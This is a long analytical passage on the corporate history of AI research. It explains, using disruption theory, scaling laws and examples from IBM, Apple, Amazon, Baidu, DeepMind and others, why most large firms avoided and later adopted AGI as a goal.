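The best-known account of this comes from the disk drive industry. Christensen and Bower (1996) found in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* that established drive makers led the industry in new technology of every sort, even radical technology, when their existing customers needed it. But they failed to develop simpler technologies that at first suited only new markets. Buyers of mainframe computers had no use for a smaller drive that held less data. Salespeople reported this, and managers backed the projects that would sell, leaving too little money and too few engineers for the small drive. By the time small drives were good enough for ordinary buyers, newer companies were making them.

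These managers were doing their jobs well. Christensen points out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that the best firms succeeded by listening to their customers and later failed for the same reason. IBM invented the disk drive in the 1950s and dominated the mainframe market, but according to Bower and Christensen in *Disruptive Technologies* (1995), it missed the rise of minicomputers by years.

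A firm can also fail because of how it organises its knowledge. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. A maker of large ceiling fans understands motors and blades, but a portable fan combines them differently, so some of what the firm knows may mislead it. Once an industry has settled on a design, firms improve the parts and stop learning about other ways to combine them. The way their departments share information comes to reflect that design.

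Their example of the transistor radio shows how much this can harm a company. In the mid-1950s engineers at RCA, then a leading American radio maker, built a prototype of a portable radio. RCA was skilled in all the technology the radio used, including transistors, circuits and speakers, but saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, a small and fairly new company, used such radios to enter the American market. For many years Sony made them with technology licensed from RCA, yet RCA had great difficulty matching them.

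Like RCA's older radios, the voice assistants of the 2010s had a settled arrangement of parts. One program turned speech into text, another worked out what kind of request it was, and a third looked up the weather or set the alarm. Engineers assigned to one part could spend years improving it without asking whether a single network might replace most of the others.

Christensen's full theory has a weak record. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes a test in which researchers consulted experts on 77 cases from two of his books. Only seven cases (9 per cent) had all four elements that the researchers took from the theory. According to the theory, newcomers can get in because established firms offer customers more than they need, but in 60 cases the experts did not think the firms had been doing this. In 30 cases they doubted that the established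 firms could have responded at all.

The theory also doesn't fit general intelligence well. Small disk drives were cheap and some customers wanted them from the start, whereas nobody could buy a general intelligence in 2012. The theory's claim that projects without customers languish does still apply, and it doesn't depend on the parts that did worst in the test.

### IBM and the business of Watson

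In February 2011 IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* It used many language-processing methods at once to suggest answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence score was high enough. IBM had built both Watson and Deep Blue without a customer waiting to buy them, so it was able to pay for such research, at least when the project had a clear end and would attract a lot of publicity.

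IBM then began selling Watson. Its revenue started to fall in 2012, and SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017) calls AI the centrepiece of the chief executive's attempt to restart growth. IBM called it "cognitive computing". "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence," Rometty said, according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*. IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness* reports that she considered IBM "the AI platform for business".

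In January 2017 the company made this a formal principle. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* says the purpose of its AI is to augment human intelligence. It adds that this position rests on science as well as principle, because such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", but it cites no science. It also promises that clients will own their business models and intellectual property, and that IBM will disclose the main sources of data behind its systems. IBM aimed these promises at buyers. A hospital would hesitate to sign with a supplier that hoped to replace its doctors, or that might use what it learned there to help a competitor.

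The principle did not strictly exclude AGI, since most definitions of AGI do not require consciousness. *AI Frontiers* (Gil, 2017), a set of slides by a vice president of IBM Research, divides AI into narrow, broad and general. Broad AI, the middle stage, handles several tasks and domains, combines different kinds of data and can explain itself. General AI learns and reasons across domains with broad autonomy, and Gil dates it "2050 and beyond".

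That date was close to what machine learning researchers were forecasting at the time, so IBM was not unusually pessimistic. It was also not very sure of the date. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* mentions estimates of around 2050 and calls them "really little more than guesswork". IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up the joint laboratory in 2017, with $240 million to spend over ten years, and it concentrated on broad AI "for the betterment of business and society".

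A rough calculation shows how much the project's value depended on that guess. Suppose an IBM executive in 2017 saw a 1 per cent chance that general AI would earn the company $1 trillion in 2050, and wanted a return of 15 per cent a year, as a company might from a risky project. The expected payoff is $10 billion, which must be divided by 1.15³³, or about 101, to give its value in 2017 of roughly $100 million. That is less than half the budget of the MIT laboratory and well under a year's spending at DeepMind. At a 10 per cent chance, the project would have been worth about $1 billion, and IBM could have justified a serious attempt.

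The goal of broad AI let IBM's researchers work on generality without promising AGI, much as Jerome Pesenti's talk of transferring skills did at Facebook. Business Insider found that IBM Research's executives thought in terms of decades and described the move from narrow to broad AI as a major challenge. IBM Research had also built a program that could debate skilled human opponents.

Watson's sales staff needed something that worked sooner. They sold a system built to win one quiz contest as if it could adapt to almost any industry. This was a kind of claim to generality, but it came from the sales department rather than the laboratory. Among other things, IBM tried to turn Watson into a tutor for schoolchildren. Satya Nitta, who had led IBM's research on AI for learning, told LA School Report, "We missed something important." Pupils have to be engaged to learn, and answering questions well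 doesn't make a program engaging. In 2022 IBM sold much of Watson's health care business.

### Apple and the phone

Apple did not let its researchers publish their work until December 2016. Secrecy helped the company keep new phone features a surprise, but it put off researchers who needed publications for their careers. One of Apple's first papers described a way to make computer-generated pictures of eyes realistic enough to train a neural network, so the company needed fewer photographs of real people.

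This fitted Apple's promises about privacy. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeat a common view that Apple had weaker AI than Google or Microsoft because it couldn't get customers' data under its stricter rules, and they suggest that some of its research was a response to this shortage of data. The companies it bought also worked on narrow AI. But privacy can't explain why Apple had no large language model. GPT-3 learned mostly from public web pages and books, which Apple could have collected without looking at anybody's messages.

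In 2018 Apple hired John Giannandrea from Google to run its AI work. He had led search and AI at Google, including Google Brain, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* credits teams under him with putting advanced AI into Photos, Translate and Gmail. He had also made his opinion of AGI clear at a San Francisco conference in September 2017, where he complained of a "huge amount of unwarranted hype". Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, noted that this view closely matched Mark Zuckerberg's in his dispute with Elon Musk.

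*Meet Apple's new SVP for ML and AI* (Peters, 2018) transcribes more of the talk. Giannandrea said that some people were unreasonably worried about the imminent arrival of AGI, and that he saw "no evidence that we're on the cusp of this". He was excited about progress in AI but called it "very practical and applied". Like IBM and Microsoft, he thought technology should augment the human intellect, not replace it, and he gave Google's search engine as an example of a tool that augments it.

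His job makes these remarks useful evidence about Google as well. Noam Shazeer and others at Google Brain hoped that language models would lead to general intelligence, but the executive responsible for their lab told the public that it was not close. So he was unlikely to order everyone at Brain to work on it.

In an August 2020 interview, Giannandrea said it was wrong to think that "bigger models in data centers somehow are more accurate", as AppleInsider's *Apple's John Giannandrea talks Apple Silicon, moving from Google to Apple* reports. 9to5Mac adds his reason, that it is better to run a model close to the data. He was defending Apple's practice of doing as much as possible on the phone. He may well have been right about sorting photographs or correcting typing, but he was wrong about language, and OpenAI had described GPT-3 less than three months earlier.

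Apple's main product, the iPhone, gave it a reason to favour small models. Storing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 350 gigabytes, while the iPhones on sale in the summer of 2020 had about 4 gigabytes of working memory. An Apple engineer who proposed something like GPT-3 would have been proposing a program that could not run on the device that earned most of the company's money. This reverses the disk drive case, where the neglected technology was too small for existing customers.

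Giannandrea already had his doubts when he joined Apple from Google, and Apple's business probably made them easier to keep. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) reports that Apple came to generative AI two years after ChatGPT made it famous.

### Amazon's three customers for AI

Amazon's AI research had three main uses before 2020. Alexa, the voice assistant it launched in 2014, needed to understand speech. Amazon's warehouses needed robots and forecasts of what people would order. Amazon Web Services, the cloud business, rented machine learning tools to other companies, and Fitzgerald and colleagues described the company's AI group as part of this business. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told shareholders in 2017 that much of machine learning's effect would come from less visible improvements to the company's core operations.

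Amazon's process for choosing projects put work without a customer at a disadvantage. Before building a new product, a team usually wrote the press release that would announce it, explaining who would use the product and why they would like it. This practice works well for a retailer but poorly for research when researchers can't predict what it will produce or when.

Amazon widened what Alexa could do by adding separate "skills", small programs that mostly came from outside developers, and had over 100,000 of them by 2019. Each skill was narrow, and Alexa's main task was to pass a request to the right one. Alexa might have led Amazon towards more general systems, because people ask an assistant about everything. Amazon did begin a contest with a more general aim in 2016, in which university teams built programs meant to chat sensibly for 20 minutes, but it left most of that work to the students.

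Amazon's cloud business gave it another reason not to start its own AGI project. Amazon could earn money from any lab that rented its computers, whichever method turned out to be right. The company said nothing about AGI until 2023 and never explained why, so this account of its motives is inferred from the businesses it was in.

### Baidu under Andrew Ng

Baidu, China's leading search company, is the closest comparison to Google. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, to run its research. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), Ng would oversee two labs in Beijing and a new one in California, where Baidu intended to spend $300 million over five years on the lab and a development office. He hoped to hire 70 people there by the end of 2015.

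Baidu had already made money from deep learning. It began using it for voice search in November 2012, four months after Kai Yu started his Beijing lab, and speech recognition errors fell by a quarter. Errors in reading printed text fell by almost a third, which helped its translation app read restaurant menus. Another network learned what made people click on adverts and used this to choose which ones to show and when. Baidu could charge more for these adverts, and its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the technology had helped raise profits.

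In the longer term, Ng and Adam Coates, who led the California lab, also wanted software that could learn without people labelling its examples. Coates said that people learn by wandering around and seeing how things work, and he hoped to find algorithms that could do the same. Yann LeCun was soon saying that if intelligence were a cake, this kind of learning would be the cake itself. At another company, the work might have been the start of an AGI programme. But Ng described his purpose in terms of users, and wanted projects that could "significantly influence" the lives of at least 100 million people.

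He also became the best-known critic of worrying about hostile AI. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He had been saying similar things for at least a year. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes a fuller version, in which he argues that in hundreds of years Mars may have colonies, and people there may be dying of pollution, but nobody can usefully work on that problem now. Ng thought job losses deserved attention much sooner, and suggested that governments pay people to study.

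The comparison with overpopulation on Mars depends on timing. Mars would become overpopulated only after a long, visible period of settlement, so people would have generations to prepare. Preparing early would make more sense if general intelligence might arrive within a few decades or with little warning, but Ng believed it would do neither. After leaving Baidu, he told Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that it might take hundreds or thousands of years and that nobody saw "a clear shot" at it.

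In early 2015 Ng based his confidence on his daily work. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", who saw no realistic path from their products to such dangers. People who shipped speech recognition did know its faults better than Musk, but they were working on systems built for one task and could learn little from them about what a different kind of research might achieve. Ng made the Mars remark in the same week that AlphaGo began beating Lee Sedol, and according to Higginbotham he expected newer kinds of learning such as AlphaGo's to be even more powerful.

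Ng left Baidu in March 2017, the month it combined its AI work in a single division. That division grew to more than 2,000 scientists and engineers, and ETF Trends reported that new research labs would work with its technology departments to "accelerate commercialization". In 2018, soon after this reorganisation, Baidu claimed to be working on AGI, but two years later Fitzgerald and colleagues could find little trace of the theme. Li, Baidu's chief executive, had meanwhile called AGI "quite far away", according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's Robin Li*, because his researchers kept finding the work harder than they had imagined. Baidu's claim therefore looks more like a passing description of its existing research than a decision to pursue AGI.

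### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent and Alibaba organised their research around their businesses even more closely. Tencent, which makes games and the messaging service WeChat, listed games and social networking among its AI lab's research areas. Its program beat top players at one of Tencent's own games. DeepMind had trained programs on games to test general learning methods, whereas Tencent could also use a strong artificial player in a product it already sold.

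Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, announced in 2017 that it would spend $15 billion over three years on a research organisation called the DAMO Academy. This was fifteen times what OpenAI's founders had pledged. One of the academy's labs worked on managing cities, a service that Alibaba sold to local governments.

### The same theory applied to Google

The theory implies that Google would behave like Baidu. Both companies made most of their money from search advertising, both brought in Ng to work on deep learning, and both used it early on to recognise speech and improve search. Google Brain fits the theory well. It got funding easily because it kept improving products that hundreds of millions of people used.

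Demand for products does not explain why Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and went on covering its losses, since no advertiser had asked for a program that played Atari games. Google could easily afford the purchase, whereas $500 million would have been more than a quarter of Baidu's profit for 2013. Wealth alone was not enough, though, because Apple was richer than both companies and made no such purchase.

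DeepMind also had a sponsor, Larry Page, who didn't need it to have customers. Page had wanted something like general intelligence since at least 2000 and could not easily be outvoted. He let the lab stay in London under its own leaders, much as Christensen advised firms to do with projects that their main business would deprive of resources. Christensen's advice explains how such a project can survive inside a large company, but not why anyone there would want it.

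Microsoft's investment in OpenAI partly fits the pattern of companies funding AI for their products, because OpenAI won Microsoft's backing by becoming useful to the company's cloud business.

The theory therefore explains well what most of these companies did, including why researchers with ambitious goals in speech or vision had nobody to fund broader work. It can't predict which company would behave differently. Li filed a patent in 1997 for ranking web pages by the links that pointed to them, a year before Page and Sergey Brin filed theirs. Li and Page both built search companies on that idea and invested early in deep learning, but nothing in the search business explains why only Page later bought a lab that aimed to build AGI.

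## Scaling results and the companies' change of position

In December 2017, nine months after Andrew Ng left Baidu, researchers there published an early version of the finding that later drew most of the industry towards general intelligence. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. As the training data grew, error fell along the same kind of smooth curve in all four areas, so a lab could estimate in advance how much more data would help. The researchers thought this predictability would help people plan research and design computers. The finding did not lead Baidu to start an AGI programme.

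Within three years OpenAI had staked its future on a similar finding. Its leaders believed in the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks, more data and more computing power will by themselves produce much more general abilities. Baidu had some of the measurements first, so the labs must have differed in how they interpreted the results as well as in what they knew.

### The scaling laws

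In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how well Transformers of different sizes predict text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss is 2.3 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, and 1.6 if it always gives it one in five.

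The team, nearly all of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The loss is a constant, N_c, divided by the number of parameters, N, all raised to a small power. N_c depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens, and has no deeper meaning. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Formulas of the same form, called power laws, relate the loss to the amount of text and computation.

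| What grows | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of the original | About 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 80% of the original | About 1,500 times |
| Computation, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 89% of the original | About 1 million times |

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend at the largest sizes they tried, although they knew it had to flatten eventually. They also found that a network's shape, such as its depth for a given size, made little difference, which was unwelcome to researchers who had built careers on designing better networks.

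This table could support either optimism or pessimism about scaling. The loss fell steadily, but halving it took a million times as much computation. Someone who had already concluded that the field would "hit the wall", as Jerome Pesenti had at Facebook, would have found no reason here to change his mind. The laws also predict only the loss, not whether a model with a lower loss can do arithmetic or follow an argument. The scaling hypothesis is that such abilities improve as the loss falls.

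The independent writer Gwern Branwen explained the reasoning in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. According to Branwen, a model in training first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words go together, and these account for most of the possible improvement. The remaining mistakes are rare, and the model can avoid them only by knowing something about the world, such as that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle improves the average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong one. Small improvements in loss late in training might therefore bring large gains in ability.

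Branwen had never found this argument convincing on its own. The approach might have required more text than exists or networks far too large to build, and somebody had to try it to find out.

### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. A good estimate of the computation needed to train such a model is six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

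$$C\approx 6\times(1.75\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{11})\approx 3.15\times10^{23}\ \text{operations.}$$

OpenAI's own figure for training GPT-3 is 3.14 × 10²³ operations. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text for GPT-2, compared with 570 gigabytes of text for GPT-3. It doesn't give the number of tokens GPT-2 processed, counting repeats. If GPT-2 had processed as many tokens as GPT-3, its training would have taken about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/117 of GPT-3's total. If it processed fewer, the fraction was smaller.

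GPT-3 had almost the same design as earlier, smaller models, but it could do a new task after reading a few examples. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text GPT-3 was reading, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 could then translate, unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic or use an invented word in a sentence. It answered 64 per cent of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples and 71 per cent with several, which matched or beat systems trained specially for the test. It did badly on some other tests, including one about whether one sentence follows from another.

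*The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that loss fell by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it seems to measure GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, loss fell by roughly a quarter. The smaller fall makes the change in the model's abilities more surprising. It also shows how little an executive deciding whether to pay for the experiment could have learned from the loss curve alone.

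A large company could afford to train GPT-3. Branwen estimated the cost at about $5 million and pointed out that GPT-3 had taken only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind had trained in 2017. DeepMind had therefore been willing to use a comparable amount of computation on a board game three years earlier.

### Why DeepMind did not build it

Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, the money and the people but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculation. DeepMind held a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which general intelligence would come from finding algorithms roughly like the brain's for memory, planning, exploration and so on, and combining them. Each algorithm might need a lot of computing power, but somebody had to invent it first. OpenAI's leaders thought that simple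 methods might produce most of these abilities without anyone designing them. The essay quotes Greg Brockman, who said of the *Dota 2* project, "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out."

OpenAI also had less to lose by betting on scale. It could not match DeepMind's staff or its funding from Google, so it would have come second if general intelligence required ten years of neuroscience research. Scale was its best chance of winning, which must have made the scaling hypothesis easier to believe.

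Branwen, an outsider, inferred what people believed from their publications and from arguments on Twitter. Demis Hassabis has since given his own account in conversations with Sebastian Mallaby, which appear in a book excerpt in UX Magazine. He had doubted language more than scale. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistakes. Hassabis thought a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would still not understand that a dropped glass smashes, or what it is like to pick one up. He believed that words had to connect to experience, and that a machine could get experience only by acting in a robot body or a simulated world. The problem of connecting words to experience is known as the grounding problem.

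Reinforcement learning in games followed from that view, because a program can easily act millions of times in a game and learn from the results. Hassabis had designed games and studied the brain, and the approach had produced AlphaGo, so in 2018 DeepMind had better evidence for it than OpenAI had for language models. DeepMind had committed to general intelligence early without knowing which research would lead to it.

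Hassabis now says that language turned out to be "more inherently grounded than we thought", partly because people who have lived in the world correct the models' answers. He had also assumed that human behaviour was almost infinitely varied. He would have guessed that describing it took something like 10⁵⁰ bits, but the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of it. He calls language models "unreasonably effective" and insists that the experiment could have failed.

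His account attributes the error to a scientific judgement, while *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former employee, attributes it to the lab's culture. DeepMind liked problems it could visibly solve, such as Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, and valued papers in leading journals. By contrast, nobody knew how long to train GPT-3 before it would count as a success, and reviewers often reject work of this kind as "just engineering". OpenAI's author list had comparatively few people with elite academic records in machine learning. Mallaby agrees on this point in his history. *Book review* quotes a passage from it in which Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

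DeepMind's scientific beliefs and its academic culture probably reinforced each other, since a lab that expects intelligence to come from new algorithms will reward people for finding them. If the lab resisted scaling mainly because of its beliefs, a striking result should have been enough to change its position, but if the main cause was its culture, it should have gone on resisting after GPT-3.

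DeepMind changed its position fairly quickly. In December 2021 it published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, told Fortune (2021) that DeepMind did not think "language or scale is the only way to go" and saw both as part of "a broader portfolio". The training figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) show that Google's other researchers changed their position too.

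| Model | Lab | Published | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Branwen had predicted that rivals would be too stubborn to follow OpenAI "until it's too late", but within two years Google had trained a model using eight times as much computation as GPT-3. It did so even though the sharing of chips at Brain had made such runs harder to arrange.

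DeepMind then corrected OpenAI's scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to spend most of their extra computing power on a bigger model and only a little on more text. By their formula, ten times the computation called for a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models as large as GPT-3. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its training text. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher and clearly beat both Gopher and GPT-3.

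DeepMind had looked down on brute-force scaling, but it was now better at planning it than OpenAI had been. DeepMind's careful scientific habits became an advantage once its leaders decided that scaling was worth studying.

### The companies adopt the goal

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had spent heavily on large models and Meta had published one with 175 billion parameters, but neither company had made general intelligence the aim of its whole AI effort. Their public commitments to that aim came afterwards, in quick succession.

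| Company | Position in 2020 | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | DeepMind only | April 2023: a single lab under Hassabis to build "general AI systems" |
| Amazon | Silence | 2023: a team with AGI in its name |
| Meta | One project at Facebook | January 2024: general intelligence as the company's aim; June 2025: Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Alibaba | Silence | February 2025: AGI as its main AI goal |
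| Microsoft | One project | November 2025: a superintelligence team |
| Apple | Silence | None announced |

Google merged Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis told staff that when DeepMind began, many people had thought general AI "a farfetched science fiction technology", and that AI, "and ultimately AGI", could now drive one of the greatest transformations in history (Google DeepMind, 2023). Sundar Pichai was more guarded in Google's announcement, where he wrote of "our most capable and responsible general AI systems" and, in the same sentence, of the next generation of products. Brain's researchers, who had once chosen their own projects, now worked in a lab with a declared goal.

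Amazon changed its position more quietly. In 2023 it put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a group building its largest language models and gave him the title of head scientist for AGI. David Luan, who had blamed Google's failure to make GPT-3 on its credit system, later ran an AGI lab for Amazon in San Francisco. Also in 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Like Microsoft in 2019, Amazon was paying for another company's research, but it was also building its own programme.

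Meta's reversal was the sharpest. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind in 2013 and offered more money than Google, according to *Book review*, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's "long term vision" was to build general intelligence and release it openly. Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* reports that in the same week Yann LeCun, still Meta's chief AI scientist, said he would be happy to get "something as smart as a cat" by the end of his career. In June 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, aiming to give everyone a "personal superintelligence".

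Microsoft was last partly because its agreement with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI by itself until the two companies revised the agreement in October 2025. About a week later, Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced the superintelligence team. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. This aim was more ambitious than Satya Nadella's older position, but it kept part of his view that AI should assist people.

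China's large companies took different positions on AGI. Alibaba told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its primary goal, and its chief executive soon began describing superintelligence as the next stage. Robin Li of Baidu kept saying that AGI was more than ten years away, although his company's researchers had published scaling results before OpenAI did. Apple has not joined the pursuit of AGI. Axios called its absence "increasingly notable" in early 2024, and the best-known contribution to the debate from inside Apple since then is a sceptical research paper on the limits of language models.

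### What changed their minds

The timing helps separate the possible causes. Google's big training runs came after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, when the main developments were scientific, so new evidence probably explains them. It explains the announcements less well. Google could have merged its labs in 2020 if GPT-3 had been reason enough, but it did so five months after ChatGPT became a popular product. At about that time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest attempt "to keep from falling behind".

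A former DeepMind engineer described a more commercial version of the same motive to Sifted, saying Google had realised that AGI might be "the world's most profitable product ever" and that somebody else might build it first. In the 2010s, a manager at Google or Amazon who wanted to build general intelligence had no customers to point to, but ChatGPT later attracted hundreds of millions. Zuckerberg told *The Verge* in January 2024 that Meta had come to think it needed general intelligence for the products it wanted to make, such as assistants that could reason and plan. The timing strongly supports the view that product needs had kept the large companies away from general intelligence, since most of them changed their aims within about two years of customers appearing.

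Zuckerberg also thought that announcing the goal would help with recruitment, because many of the best researchers want to work on the most ambitious problems. Musk had made almost the same argument to OpenAI's founders in 2015. By 2025 Meta was also using large sums of money to recruit, and Sam Altman said that it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A public commitment to AGI had once risked putting good researchers off, but companies now had a reputational reason to make one.

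The companies committed themselves to AGI while most researchers still doubted that scaling would produce it. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, cites an early 2025 survey by the field's main professional association in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weak evidence about who was right, because the companies were by then doing more than adding parameters, and models have improved a great deal since. At Meta the doubters included the chief scientist, whose objections influenced the company while Zuckerberg agreed with them or had no strong view, but not once Zuckerberg wanted something else.

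Brin describes OpenAI's decision to scale up the Transformer as "a super smart insight" and adds that "our people like Ilya" had gone there to do it. Ilya Sutskever, a leading believer in scaling, had worked at Google Brain before he helped found OpenAI. Google had also employed Noam Shazeer, but the company as a whole did not act on their belief in scaling until a rival's product pushed it to do so.

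### AGI as a marketing term

Some critics think the companies adopted their new goal mainly to raise money. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI works as "the argument to end all other arguments". In its view, the promise justifies almost any spending on data centres, lets governments put off regulation, and draws attention away from the faults of present systems, since the next system will supposedly fix them. The institute compares this with the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent about $1 billion on ambitious AI and missed its targets.

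Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how the promise of general intelligence can last. Ordinary hype about a product ends when people buy it and find out what it does. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some unstated date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. The goal is also vague enough for investors with different hopes to support it, and venture capital funds are set up to seek this kind of enormous, uncertain return.

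The critics are right that the term "AGI" had become valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic needed more outside investment than any software company had needed before, and a goal worth trillions of dollars makes losses of billions look sensible. The argument fits Google and Meta less well, because both could pay for most of their research out of advertising profits, though their executives also had to justify the spending to shareholders. It can't explain the early commitments, because the term was then more likely to put off investors and recruits. The institute also exaggerates when it writes that AI firms constantly describe AGI as "months or weeks away". The industry forecasts it cites include Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years.

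Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects signs that AGI, if it was chiefly a marketing term, soon began to lose its appeal. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had "always disliked" it, and his sister Daniela, its president, called it "outdated". Nadella did not expect AGI, as Microsoft's contract defined it, "anytime soon". Marc Benioff of Salesforce, whose former chief scientist had hoped to build AGI, compared the talk about it to "hypnosis".

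Gizmodo suspected that the executives were lowering expectations because language models could not deliver. That was plausible at the start of 2026, but the models' progress during the year has made it much less so. Several of the executives had more specific reasons. Nadella was negotiating or defending a contract in which a declaration of AGI could cost Microsoft money. Others found the term "AGI" too vague to plan around, as Jerome Pesenti had in 2020. Meanwhile, the companies were spending more than ever on developing AI.

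Many companies replaced the term AGI with another. Meta and Microsoft named their new groups after superintelligence, a more ambitious goal that is no better defined. But Greg Brockman was still measuring OpenAI's new model against AGI in September 2026.
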